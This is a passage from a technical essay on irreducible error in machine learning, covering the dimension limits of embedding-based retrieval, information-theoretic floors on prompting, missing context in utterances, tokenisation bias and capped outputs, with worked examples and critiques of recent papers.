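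A trained network may treat two cases as the same even though other weights would have distinguished them. The resulting error is an approximation error only if no model in the class can distinguish them, which is hard to establish for a large network. This is easier to establish for search systems that represent each document by one vector, because geometry limits what any such system can do.

### Which documents one vector can find

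Many search systems use a neural network to turn each document and query into an *embedding*, a list of d numbers. They return the k documents whose embeddings have the highest dot product with the query's. They can compute the document embeddings in advance, which makes the search fast. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, argued that d limits which sets of documents a query can return.

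When vectors have two dimensions and length one, the documents are points on a circle and the two best matches for any query are always neighbours. Queries can therefore return only 46 of the 1,035 pairs among 46 documents. To see why, take documents A, B, C and D in order round the circle, so that the lines AC and BD cross. Scores change linearly across the plane, so the score at the crossing point is at least the lower of A's and C's scores and at most the higher of B's and D's. So no query can score both A and C above both B and D. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) uses Radon's theorem to extend this argument to any dimension.

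Weller and colleagues' first version of the argument used the *sign rank* of a table. The table has a row for each query and a column for each document, with +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it is not. The system's scores form a second table of the same size. Each score is a dot product of two d-dimensional vectors, so the second table has rank at most d, meaning that all its rows are weighted sums of the same d or fewer rows.

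If the system ranks every relevant document above every irrelevant one, each row of scores has a threshold that separates the two groups. Subtracting each row's threshold from its scores makes the relevant entries positive and the irrelevant ones negative, and raises the table's rank by at most one. The sign rank is the lowest rank of any table with those signs, so d must be at least the sign rank minus one, and a d equal to the sign rank is always enough.

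This limit is very low. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1985 result by Alon, Frankl and Rödl that the sign rank is at most 2k + 1 if no query has more than k relevant documents, however many documents there are. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the required dimension grows with k but not with the size of the collection.

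Four dimensions can be enough to find every pair of documents. If the documents are numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and document t has the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴), then the query (140, −69, 14, −1) finds documents 2 and 5. The score of document t is 100 − (t − 2)²(t − 5)², which is 100 for documents 2 and 5, 96 for documents 3 and 4, and lower for all the others. The same method works for any pair in a collection of any size.

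Such constructions require high precision because most systems scale their vectors to length one, which makes the differences between scores tiny. For pairs among 46 documents, Bangachev and colleagues' bound for a five-dimensional construction guarantees a margin of only about 0.00000001 on each side of the threshold. Rounding errors or a small change of wording could alter the results.

Weller and colleagues have since moved the sign-rank argument to an appendix, where they acknowledge that it depends only on k. Their main theorem now requires every relevant document to score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one. Queries for different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of such vectors fit in d dimensions. If n is the number of documents and C(n, k) the number of sets of size k, this gives:

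d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the bound is 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

The figures for larger sets need correcting. Wang and colleagues show that no embedding of a large collection, in any number of dimensions, can give every set of k documents a gap larger than about 1/√k. Setting γ to 0.1 requires a gap of 0.2, which is impossible once k exceeds 25. So no embedding meets Weller and colleagues' requirement for sets of 100 or 1,000, and a real system would have to accept a smaller gap. Bangachev and colleagues prove that getting close to the largest possible margin requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), which for small k grows slowly with the collection size n.

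### Free embeddings

Weller and colleagues looked for the limit by experiment, using no text and no neural network. They gave every document and every query its own vector, with one query for each possible pair of documents, and adjusted the vectors directly until each query returned its pair. Because they optimised these "free embeddings" on the test items themselves, there were no new cases to generalise to and so no estimation error. They then added documents until the optimiser could no longer get every pair right.

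| Dimensions | Collection size at which the optimiser failed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | measured |
| 5 | 14 | measured |
| 12 | 47 | measured |
| 20 | 120 | measured |
| 45 | 626 | measured |
| 512 | 500,000 | extrapolated |
| 1,024 | 4 million | extrapolated |
| 4,096 | 250 million | extrapolated |

"On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval" concluded that even the largest embeddings couldn't represent all combinations of documents in a web-sized collection. This conclusion relies on extrapolating a cubic curve fitted to dimensions 4 to 45, up to a dimension about ninety times the largest tested.

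The measured figures have a more serious problem. In theory, five dimensions are enough for any number of documents, even with vectors of length one, but the optimiser failed at 14 documents. Free embeddings remove estimation error but not optimisation error. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with two training losses. One was InfoNCE, which Weller and colleagues had used, and which compares each relevant document's score with the scores of all the others. The other was a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question.

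Bangachev and colleagues got results consistent with the original ones when they used InfoNCE. When they used the sigmoid loss, the dimension required stayed close to five and hardly depended on the number of documents, and the margins were larger. They say this is probably because the vectors that minimise the sigmoid loss are exactly those that separate relevant from irrelevant documents, which isn't true of InfoNCE. The measured curve therefore reflects the choice of loss at least as much as the geometry. Weller and colleagues had found InfoNCE the best of the losses they compared, though they accept in their appendix that sigmoid losses can solve the problem in fewer dimensions.

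### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset called LIMIT to test real systems. Each document lists things that a fictional person likes, and each query asks who likes one of them. Exactly two documents are relevant to each of the 1,000 queries, and the queries cover nearly all the pairs among 46 documents. The full version adds almost 50,000 documents that are not relevant to any query.

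The table compares single-vector systems with two alternatives by *recall*, the percentage of relevant documents that each system found. BM25, a lexical method, scores documents by the query words they contain. GTE-ModernColBERT, a multi-vector system, keeps a vector for each token, matches each query token to the most similar document token, and adds up the scores.

| System | Type | Recall in top 2 of 46 documents | Recall in top 100 of 50,000 documents |
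|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | single-vector | 54.3 | 18.9 |
| GritLM 7B | single-vector | 38.4 | 12.9 |
| Gemini Embed | single-vector | 33.7 | 10.0 |
| E5-Mistral 7B | single-vector | 29.5 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 Embed | single-vector | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | multi-vector | 83.5 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | lexical | 97.8 | 93.6 |

BM25's lead depends on matching words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, its score on the small version fell by more than 89%, below the scores of most single-vector systems. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given all 46 documents and all the queries together, answered every query correctly.

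The number of dimensions can't be the main cause of the failures, although Weller and colleagues blame it, because these systems have far more dimensions than the task needs. Weller and colleagues' free embeddings handled the 46 documents with 12 dimensions, and their theorem requires only nine to cover every pair among 50,000 documents with γ at 0.1. Scores do generally rise with dimension. Promptriever's recall in the top 100, for example, grows from 0.1% with 32 dimensions to 18.9% with 4,096. But S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that dimension alone cannot explain the results.

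Training experiments support the same conclusion. When Weller and colleagues trained a 1,024-dimensional model on the test queries, it found 96.5% of the relevant documents in its top two results, compared with 1% when they trained it on similar queries about other items. The 96.5% score shows that the model can represent nearly all the answers, so the difficulty lies in learning a rule that works for new queries. Weller and colleagues instead took the 1% score to mean that the task is intrinsically hard rather than merely unfamiliar.

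Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, tested separately whether good query vectors exist and whether a model can learn to compute them. They froze the document vectors and searched for the best vector for each query. On LIMIT, perfect query vectors existed for both models tested, including one with only 768 dimensions. They then trained the larger model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, to compute the query vectors from text, using 700 of the queries. Its recall was 100% on those but only 6.8% on the other 300, although every relevant document had appeared in training. A multi-vector model trained on the same queries scored 99.8% on the new ones, perhaps because it is designed to match query words to document words.

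Estimation error can also produce a perfect score in training and a poor one on new queries. Neither team reports how the score changes as the number of training queries grows, so their experiments don't show whether a much larger set would help. Wikum and colleagues add that a different training set-up might produce a better query encoder.

They also prove that a suitable model class and plenty of data may not be enough. In their constructed task, each document has a binary code. Each query calls for a particular code, and each digit of that code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. Changing one word in the query can therefore lead to completely different documents. A small neural network can compute the rule, and a learner that examines individual examples can work it out from about twice as many queries as there are keywords.

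But a learner that uses the data only through averages of limited precision needs exponentially many such averages to do better than chance. Under certain conditions, this limit applies to common forms of gradient descent. Such a learner's remaining error is optimisation error, and it would persist with unlimited data. The paper calls the task contrived and doesn't claim that LIMIT is hard for the same reason.

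### Do real queries reach the limit?

All these bounds apply to systems that must be able to return every possible set of k documents, but real users ask for very few of those sets. For example, the QUEST dataset has 3,357 queries with 20 relevant documents each, while its 325,000 documents can form about 7 × 10⁹¹ sets of 20. Weller and colleagues reply that test sets are small because labelling is expensive, and that users can ask for unusual combinations, such as novels from 1849 or novels by George Sand. This is a fair objection to relying on existing benchmarks, but it doesn't show that users will ask for a large share of the possible sets. Weller and colleagues also give no bound for systems that are allowed to get some sets wrong.

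Wikum and colleagues tested real queries by measuring the best recall that frozen document vectors could support on 19 datasets besides LIMIT. It was above 95% for most of them. The clearest exception was a set of questions about COVID-19, with almost 500 relevant documents per query, where the best query vectors they found reached a recall of 74% with 2,560 dimensions and 49% with 768. These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed better vectors, but they suggest that dimension matters more when queries have many relevant documents. On BRIGHT, a collection of difficult questions, the trained Qwen model's recall averaged 98.2% on the training queries and 24.5% on new ones.

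*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs patterns of relevance for which the dimension of a single-vector system must grow exponentially with a size parameter m, while a multi-vector system needs only about m⁶ numbers per query and document. Since 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough when no query has more than k relevant documents, some queries in these patterns must have exponentially many relevant documents. For these patterns, the error comes from the single-vector class itself, so neither more training queries nor a better optimiser would remove it.

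## Errors set by what the input tells the model

A model from a good class can train on unlimited data and still make mistakes if its input doesn't determine the answer. Suppose a pharmacy stocks eight drugs, two of each of four types. A patient phones to renew one of them, and the receptionist writes down only its type. For a pharmacist who thinks all eight are equally likely, identifying the drug takes three bits of information. The note provides two, so two candidates remain however long the pharmacist studies it.

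### Why processing cannot restore lost information

The general rule is the *data-processing inequality*. Write Θ for the drug that the patient wants, W for what the patient said, Z for the note and Y for the pharmacist's conclusion. Each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. If I stands for mutual information, then:

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; Z) ≤ I(Θ; W)

The pharmacist works only from the note, which is the same for both drugs of a type, so she cannot work out which one the patient asked for. The information lost between W and Z is what the patient's own words would add for someone who had already read the note, which here is one bit.

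Past examples can still improve her guesses. If the pharmacy's records show that patients want the more popular drug of each pair nine times in ten, she can guess that drug and be right 90% of the time instead of half. But once she knows these frequencies, more records won't reduce her remaining 10% error rate. Looking up the patient's file would, because it would give her a different input.

### From missing information to mistakes

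*Fano's inequality* converts missing information into a minimum error rate. Suppose K tasks are equally likely, and someone who sees only Z guesses the task and is wrong with probability e. A helper who wants to correct the guess must first say whether it is right. This takes h(e) bits on average, where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If the guess is wrong, the helper must also say which of the other K − 1 tasks is the right one, which takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. Together these must cover H(Θ | Z), the uncertainty about the task that remains after seeing Z:

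H(Θ | Z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

Since h(e) is never more than one bit, it follows that:

e ≥ 1 − (I(Θ; Z) + 1) / log₂ K

With 1,024 tasks, log₂ K is 10, so if Z carries 5 bits about the task, the error rate is at least 1 − 6/10, or 40%. The actual rate depends on how that information is spread across cases. If Z always narrows the choice to 32 equally likely tasks, the best guess is wrong 97% of the time. If Z identifies the task exactly in half of all cases and gives no information in the other half, it still carries 5 bits on average, but the best guess is wrong about half the time.

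### Prompts as a channel

Mguni and colleagues apply both inequalities to language models. In their account, a user knows the task and writes a prompt. A *prompt interpreter* turns the prompt into an internal context, and a *base solver* produces the answer from that context, without direct access to the task. The two need not be separate parts of the network. The split distinguishes failure to interpret a request correctly from inability to carry it out.

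They list four conditions for reliable inference of the task. A user who wants a contract translated for readers in Quebec can illustrate them:

1. *Objective alignment*: the system aims at the answer that the user wants. This fails if the system's instructions are to summarise contracts instead of translating them.
2. *Task representability*: for every task, some prompt makes the system behave as the task requires. This fails if no wording gets Quebec French out of the system.
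3. *Task identifiability*: the prompt determines the task. This fails if the user writes only "translate this".
4. *Information preservation*: the interpreter loses nothing about the task. This fails if the system shortens a long prompt and drops the words "for readers in Quebec".

Mguni and colleagues claim that breaking any of these conditions creates an error floor. This is too strong, because losing the word "Quebec" does no harm if the contract would read the same in Paris. Their Theorem 1 avoids the problem by assuming that the tasks call for sufficiently different answers. It covers lost information only, and a separate theorem covers answers that the system may not give. Theorem 1 reads:

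risk ≥ αδ [1 − (B + log 2) / log K]₊

- The risk is the average KL divergence of the system's forecast from the forecast that the user would consider ideal.
- K is the number of tasks in some chosen set, all equally likely.
- α is the probability that the user's task belongs to this set.
- B is an upper limit on the information about the task, within this set, that reaches the solver.
- δ measures how different the tasks are. Whatever forecast the solver makes, its divergences from the ideal forecasts of any two tasks in the set average at least δ.
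- The subscript plus sign means that a negative bracket counts as zero.

With logarithms to base 2, log 2 is one bit. If K is 1,024 and B is 5 bits, the bracket is 1 − 6/10, and the risk is at least 0.4αδ.

The proof is easiest to follow with an imaginary observer who sees the system's forecast and guesses the task whose ideal forecast is closest to it. When the observer guesses wrong, the system's forecast is at least as far from the true task's ideal as from the guessed task's ideal. Its divergence from the true task's ideal is therefore at least the average of the two divergences, which is at least δ. So the risk is at least δ times the observer's error rate, and Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on that rate.

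This argument comes from a lemma in the appendix. The main proof uses a different argument, and one of its steps can fail when every task has a posterior probability below one third. A prompt that leaves 32 equally likely tasks meets this condition, so the lemma is needed there.

The lower bound can also be far below the real loss. If the solver can express any forecast, δ is at most one bit, because an even mixture of two ideal forecasts is never more than one bit away from either. The lower bound in the example is therefore at most 0.4 bits. If each of the 1,024 tasks has a different correct answer, the true minimum loss is 5 bits, which is all of the missing information.

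### Which terms vanish with data

Mguni and colleagues also derive PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how far a measured error is likely to be from the true one, even if someone chose the prompts after seeing the results. Suppose a team tests its prompts on M tasks with N examples of each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound has the form:

true risk ≤ measured risk + √(D/N) + √(D/M)

D is the KL divergence of the team's chosen distribution of prompts from a reference distribution fixed in advance, so it is larger when the team has tailored its prompts more closely to the results. Both square roots tend to zero as M and N grow, provided D grows more slowly. Increasing only M or only N isn't enough. For example, if D is 5, then 10 tasks with a million examples each give terms of about 0.002 and 0.7.

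The floor from Theorem 1 contains neither M nor N, so it remains as both go to infinity. Mguni and colleagues point out that taking this limit adds test data, not training data. A larger test measures the error more accurately but doesn't reduce it. Unlimited training data wouldn't remove the floor either, because Theorem 1 holds for every solver, however it was trained.

The two sets of results rest on different assumptions about prompts. Theorem 1 lets the prompt depend on the task, as real prompts do, but the main PAC-Bayes theorems draw prompts from the same distribution for every task, so they carry no information about which task the user has in mind.

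### How much a prompt could carry

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 16.6 bits per token, so a 100-token prompt could carry up to about 1,660 bits. A single token would be enough to pick one task out of 1,024, which takes 10 bits. Prompt length isn't the problem for most everyday requests, but some tasks exceed the limit. No 100-token prompt can specify an arbitrary 1,000-byte file, which takes 8,000 bits.

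The bound matters because users write far less than the prompt could hold. Mguni and colleagues define B as the information about the task that gets through, not the length of the text, and they show how users' habits limit it. If a user's mix of prompts for each task diverges from some fixed reference mix by B bits on average, the prompts carry at most B bits about the task. For example, a programmer who writes "fix this" for every fault conveys nothing about which fault it is.

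Clarifying questions raise B. Each answer to a yes-or-no question adds at most one bit, so a system left with 32 equally likely tasks could find the right one with five well-chosen questions. After four of these questions, B would be 9 and the bound in Theorem 1 would be zero. But two tasks would remain and the best guess would still be wrong half the time, so a bound of zero doesn't mean the request is clear.

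Mguni and colleagues conclude that language models are not universal problem solvers "through prompting alone". That follows, but the same conclusion holds for human experts. A translator who receives only the words "translate this" lacks the same information as the model and has the same minimum error. The theorem is best read as a limit on one-message requests, and Mguni and colleagues recommend interaction, feedback and richer inputs.

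### A floor that may not matter

A positive floor can be too small to matter, as Mguni and colleagues' medical example shows. A patient's pain has a true severity θ, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The ideal forecast of the treatment needed is a bell curve centred on θ, with variance σ² representing biological variation. The patient reports only a whole number from 1 to 10, so each report covers a range of severities 0.1 wide.

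The best the system can do is centre its forecast on the middle of the band. The severity within a band has a variance of 0.1²/12, or 1/1,200. The KL formula for two bell curves of equal variance then gives a minimum average loss of:

(1/1,200) / (2σ²) = 1/(2,400σ²)

Unlimited patient data would not reduce the loss, which is 0.167 nats (natural-log units) when σ is 0.05 but only 0.010 nats when σ is 0.2. The loss is smaller in the second case because the coarse report's typical error of about 0.03 is small compared with a biological variation of 0.2.

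This calculation also assumes that the system keeps the variance of its forecast at σ². A system that widened its forecast to allow for the coarse report could reduce the loss from 0.167 to about 0.144 nats. Reporting pain on a scale of 100 points would reduce it much further, to a hundredth of the original 0.167.

A photograph of the inflammation might also help, but only to the extent that the model's image encoder keeps the relevant detail.

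### What an utterance leaves out

Mguni and colleagues don't estimate B for real prompts. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, estimate the missing information in several languages, two of them natural. They write M for what a speaker means, U for the utterance and C for the context, which includes the surroundings, the people present and the earlier conversation. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance has two parts:

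H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that remains for a listener who knows the context. I(M; C | U) is the information about the meaning that the context adds to the utterance. When a builder shouts "Slab!", a workmate understands that he should bring one, but someone who reads the word on its own may not. Cheng and Cotterell assume that people usually understand each other, so that the first term is small and most of the uncertainty comes from missing context.

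Fano's inequality then limits the accuracy p of any method that recovers the meaning from the utterance alone, when the number of possible meanings |M| is finite:

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − h(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1)

Because p appears on both sides, its largest possible value is found numerically. The limit applies to any representation of the utterance, including the internal activations of a perfect learner with unlimited text.

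Cheng and Cotterell's first test used six artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen utterances. Ten of the utterances have fixed meanings, and each of the other five could have any of the ten meanings, depending on the context. In one language, speakers use the fixed utterances 60% of the time, which leaves an average of 1.33 bits of uncertainty about the meaning and gives an accuracy ceiling of about 80%. The best a listener without context can actually do is 64%, by understanding all the fixed utterances and guessing the rest. Their trained networks stayed below the ceiling in all six languages. Any network would stay below a correct ceiling, apart from sampling luck, so this result is more a check on the calculations than a finding about networks.

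### Dropped pronouns

Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the context makes it clear, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?". Cheng and Cotterell tested whether language models' representations of a television subtitle can be used to predict which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant. Their dataset had 904,996 subtitles, each containing exactly one pronoun, spoken or dropped. Speakers dropped the pronoun in 20.3% of the subtitles. For each of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, Cheng and Cotterell trained small networks to predict the pronoun from the model's activations, using a subsample of 50,000 subtitles. Three of the six models had been trained on images as well as text.

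A simple baseline copies the pronoun if it is present and otherwise guesses "I". This is right 85% of the time, and none of the models did much better. The ceiling is 93% in the paper's figure and 94% in its text.

Nearly 80% of the subtitles contain the answer, so the baseline's 85% accuracy means it recovers only about a quarter of the dropped pronouns, while a ceiling of 93% would allow about two thirds. The experiment doesn't show whether the models failed because the words lack the information or because the models and the networks reading them failed to extract it. Cheng and Cotterell accept that larger models might get closer to the ceiling.

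The ceiling may be too low because it appears to come from sorting the subtitles into only 13 forms, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun. The models receive whole sentences, and the other words may give clues to the missing pronoun. Those clues would reduce H(M | U) and raise the ceiling.

### Naming colours

The last experiment used a game in which two players see the same three colour chips. One player describes a target chip, for example as "darkish red", and the other, the listener, picks it out. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. They trained networks to predict the target's colour from a model's representation of the description, without the chips as input. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within a distance ε of the true colour, in a space where each coordinate runs from 0 to 1. With ε at 0.2, their ceiling on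 accuracy is 70%, and all six models scored below it.

Since colours are continuous, Fano's inequality doesn't apply directly. Cheng and Cotterell therefore choose grid points at least 2ε apart and replace each colour with the nearest grid point. They assume that an estimate within ε of the true colour always has the same nearest grid point as that colour. This is false when the true colour is almost equally close to two grid points.

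As a one-dimensional example, suppose the possible meanings run from 0 to 2, ε is 0.5, and the grid points are 0, 1 and 2. If the speaker always means either 0.49 or 0.51, with equal probability, and the utterance gives no clue which, an estimate of 0.5 is always within ε, so the true accuracy is 100%. But the two meanings have different nearest grid points, and the formula gives a ceiling of about 77%. Real colours can also lie anywhere between grid points, so the 70% is not a guaranteed limit.

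The ceiling is also an estimate because most descriptions are too rare to count how often each one goes with each colour. Cheng and Cotterell therefore used the loss of a trained classifier in place of H(M | U), and a better classifier would raise the ceiling.

The experiments show that isolated sentences leave out information, but a chatbot usually receives more than one sentence. Earlier subtitles might reveal who is speaking to whom. Cheng and Cotterell's formula counts those subtitles as context, together with the pictures and the social situation, so I(M; C | U) mixes information that a longer text could supply with information that no text contains. They leave the question of how much added context would help to future work. Until someone separates the two kinds of information, we can learn little from their figures about the limits of a model that reads the whole conversation.

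### Learning meaning from text alone

Learning what words mean is a different problem from recovering what one speaker meant. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagined an octopus that listens in on two people through an undersea cable. It might learn which words tend to follow which, but it never sees the world the two people talk about.

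*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates this argument to the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between *linguistic meaning*, the standing meaning an expression has in any context, and *speaker meaning*, what a person intends by it on one occasion. Bender and Koller define meaning through speakers' intentions. Cheng and Cotterell's limit also concerns speaker meaning, so it leaves open whether a large body of text could teach linguistic meaning.

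*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) addresses a question closer to linguistic meaning, namely whether a learner can work out from text that two expressions have the same value. The learner can use *assertions*, pieces of text that give indirect clues to meaning. The paper proves that for some languages in which meaning depends on context, no program can solve this problem in general, even with unlimited text. This limit comes from what programs can compute, so a bit count like Cheng and Cotterell's would not reveal it.

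Merrill and colleagues' proof concerns formal languages and requires the learner to match the relations between meanings exactly. A model of ordinary English could fall short of that standard and still understand most sentences. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, concluded that scepticism about whether future models could understand language might be premature. They thought it far from obvious that such models ever would, but knew of no decisive reason why they couldn't.

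### How reliable an outside signal must be

If the text lacks the necessary information, a search result, a tool or a human check may supply it. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, uses a simple model to work out how reliable this outside information must be. In the model, a source with two hidden states produces a sequence of 0s and 1s. In one state the digits strictly alternate, and in the other each digit is a fair coin toss.

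Suppose the two states are equally likely at the start and the state never changes, although Corielli lets it switch. After the digits 0, 1, 0, the alternating state has a probability of 0.8, so the ideal forecast gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.9. If the source is actually in the random state, the true probability is 0.5. More training text won't correct the forecast, because 0.9 is the best estimate from those digits alone.

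Corielli calls this "false authority", which is a little harsh. Of all the sequences that begin 0, 1, 0, nine in ten continue with a 1, so the forecast is accurate on average. It looks overconfident only to someone who knows the state. Not knowing the state adds about 0.27 bits of loss per forecast on average, and this is the interface term for the missing information.

A common remedy for overconfident output is to raise the sampling *temperature*, which makes a model's choices more random. At a temperature of 2, the probability of a 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.75. This is closer to the truth if the source is random, but if the source alternates, the chance of a wrong digit rises from 10% to 25%. The data-processing inequality implies that no such adjustment can add information about the state.

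An outside signal can reduce this error. Suppose a tool that is correct with probability γ reports that the source is random. The random state becomes the more probable one only if γ is greater than the probability of the alternating state given the text, which is 0.8 here. The report lowers the probability of the alternating state to 0.57 if the tool is right 75% of the time, and to 0.31 if it is right 90% of the time. Only a perfectly reliable tool removes the error completely.

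Corielli also assumes that the model has learned what the tool's reports mean. A model that had never seen such reports in training might ignore a perfectly reliable one, even though its input contained the answer. Training on more examples that include the tool's reports could remove this error.

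## Errors set by tokenisation and by permitted outputs

An interface can cause errors even when it loses no information. Language models receive text through a *tokeniser*, a program that cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Joining the tokens recovers the original text. But the position of a cut can depend on the letters after it, so the tokens in a prompt may imply something false about what comes next.

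### A prompt that rules out the right answer

In *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024) use a two-letter language to demonstrate the problem. After an A, the next letter is another A 80% of the time. After a B, the next letter is equally likely to be A or B. The vocabulary is A, B and AA, and the tokeniser works from left to right, always taking the longest token that fits, so it cuts BAAAB into B, AA, A and B.

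The tokeniser uses the token A only when the next letter is not A, because otherwise it would use AA. B therefore always follows the token A in the training data, and a perfectly trained model learns this. If a user types BA, the model predicts B with certainty, although the true probability of B is 20%. The prediction is correct after BAA, where the last token is AA, but wrong again after BAAA, where the last token is A. More training data would only move the predicted probability of B after the token A closer to 100%.

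Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) call this "tokenisation mismatch" in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* and regard it as users misusing the tokeniser. In training, a single A marks where the text continued with B, but in a prompt it may just mark where the user stopped typing. A different kind of training data could in principle correct the error. If engineers cut some texts at random points and tokenised the pieces separately, the model would sometimes see an A after the token A.

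Chat systems mostly avoid the problem, because a special marker that never merges with other text separates the user's message from the reply. The problem matters more for tools that complete unfinished text, such as code editors, where the user may stop in the middle of a word.

### Recovering the true probabilities

Phan and colleagues' correction uses only the token probabilities that the model already gives. To find the probability that A comes after BA, it works as follows:

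1. Go back to the last token in the prompt that isn't part of any longer token. Here that is B. Later letters can't change the cut after it, so it implies nothing false about them.
2. Find the probability that the text after B starts with AA, which is the A already in the prompt plus the A in question. Only the token AA starts this way, and the model gives it a probability of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.
3. Find the probability that the text after B starts with A. The tokens AA and A both start this way, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5.
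4. Divide the first probability by the second. The result is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which is the true value.

Finding the probability of B after BA takes one more step, because no token starts with AB. The algorithm multiplies the probability of the first token, A, which is 0.1, by the probability that B comes next, which is 1. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.2, again the true value. For longer strings, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of the tokens that would cover the whole string, then takes the string's first token and repeats the process on the rest. The number of model runs grows in proportion to the length of the string.

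Many language models use *byte-pair encoding* (BPE), which builds tokens by merging neighbouring pieces in a fixed order. Adding a letter to the end of a word can therefore change how the earlier letters are split. Llama 2's tokeniser, for example, keeps "hello" whole but splits "hellow" into "h" and "ellow". For BPE, Phan and colleagues try each position in a string where the last token could begin, tokenise everything before it, and add up the probabilities of the tokens that would cover the rest.

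The test of both algorithms used a small GPT-2-style model trained on text with a two-letter alphabet, where each letter depended on the previous three. Forecasts taken directly from the tokens were badly wrong, and some gave zero probability to letters that do occur. The corrected forecasts closely matched the true probabilities. Since the correction doesn't change the model's weights, the model must already have learned these probabilities, and the form of the query caused the error. An analyst who saw only the direct forecasts might have blamed the model class, because more data would not have helped.

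The algorithms work for any model that uses these tokenisers, but if the model has learned the wrong probabilities, the corrected forecast will be wrong too.

### How the vocabulary affects probabilities

Lesci and colleagues studied a different effect of tokenisation. A tokeniser may have "hello" as a single token in its vocabulary, or may have to split it into "he" and "llo". They asked how much this changes the probability that a trained model gives to "hello".

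Lesci and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity* design, which measures the effect of an arbitrary cut-off by comparing cases just on either side of it. Comparing all strings inside the vocabulary with all strings outside it would be misleading, because a string's frequency partly determines whether it enters the vocabulary. BPE adds tokens one at a time until it reaches a set number, such as 32,000. The candidates just before and just after that point are much alike, but only the earlier ones become tokens. Lesci and colleagues fitted a trend to the log-probabilities of candidates near the cut-off and measured the jump at the cut-off.

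In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for those just outside. Having its own token therefore made a string about 17 times as probable, a difference of 2.88 nats. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

The effect starts out large because an untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so a two-token string is roughly 32,000 times less probable than a one-token string. In the small model, the effect fell sharply in the first 2,000 training steps, then slowly grew again until training ended at step 50,000. It didn't seem to shrink as the largest models trained, and Lesci and colleagues suggest that it may be a lasting property of language models.

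Even so, the effect is not an error floor. Lesci and colleagues prove that it is zero in any model that has learned the true distribution, because the text then has the same probability however the tokeniser cuts it. The effect they measured must therefore come from some mixture of approximation, estimation and optimisation error, which their experiment doesn't separate. It was weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, where the strings near the cut-off are more common, which suggests that more examples of a string may help. But it was about the same with 32,000 tokens as with 128,000. All the models were small and trained on English text.

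### Forecasts that the system may not give

A system may also have the right answer but not be allowed to give it. Theorem 2 of Mguni and colleagues covers this case. Let P be the forecast that the user would consider ideal and Δ the smallest KL divergence of any permitted forecast from P. Then:

risk ≥ average of Δ over all cases

The system's forecast is one of the permitted ones, so its divergence from P is at least Δ in each case, and its average divergence is at least the average of Δ. If Δ is at least ε in a fraction β of cases, the risk is at least βε.

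In their example, a clinician asks for the probability that a patient needs urgent care, but a safety rule caps the system's answer. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 and the cap is 0.7. The best permitted answer is the closest one, 0.7, and its divergence from the truth is:

0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.226 − 0.110 = 0.116 nats

If one patient in five is like this, the risk is at least 0.023 nats. More patient records might make the system more certain that the true figure is 0.9, but it would still report 0.7.

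How much the cap matters depends on how the clinician uses the number. If she sends every patient above 0.5 to urgent care, the cap doesn't change her decisions. If her threshold is 0.8, no patient will reach it, because the cap is 0.7. If she knew about the cap, she could partly correct for it by reading 0.7 as "0.7 or more".

The losses from restricted outputs and from missing information don't always add up, although Mguni and colleagues describe them as additive. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 for half the patients and 0.3 for the others, and the request doesn't show which group a patient belongs to. The best forecast is then 0.6, which is within the cap, so the cap adds no loss. In their final theorem, Mguni and colleagues more cautiously use only the larger of the two floors.

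A designer may have chosen the cap deliberately, for example to prevent false alarms when a patient's test results are missing. Theorem 2 measures loss against what the user wants, so a system that works as its designer intended can still have a high floor. The same is true of a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests. Removing the floor would require permitting more outputs, and whether that is wise depends on why the designer restricted them.

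### When the full answer is very long

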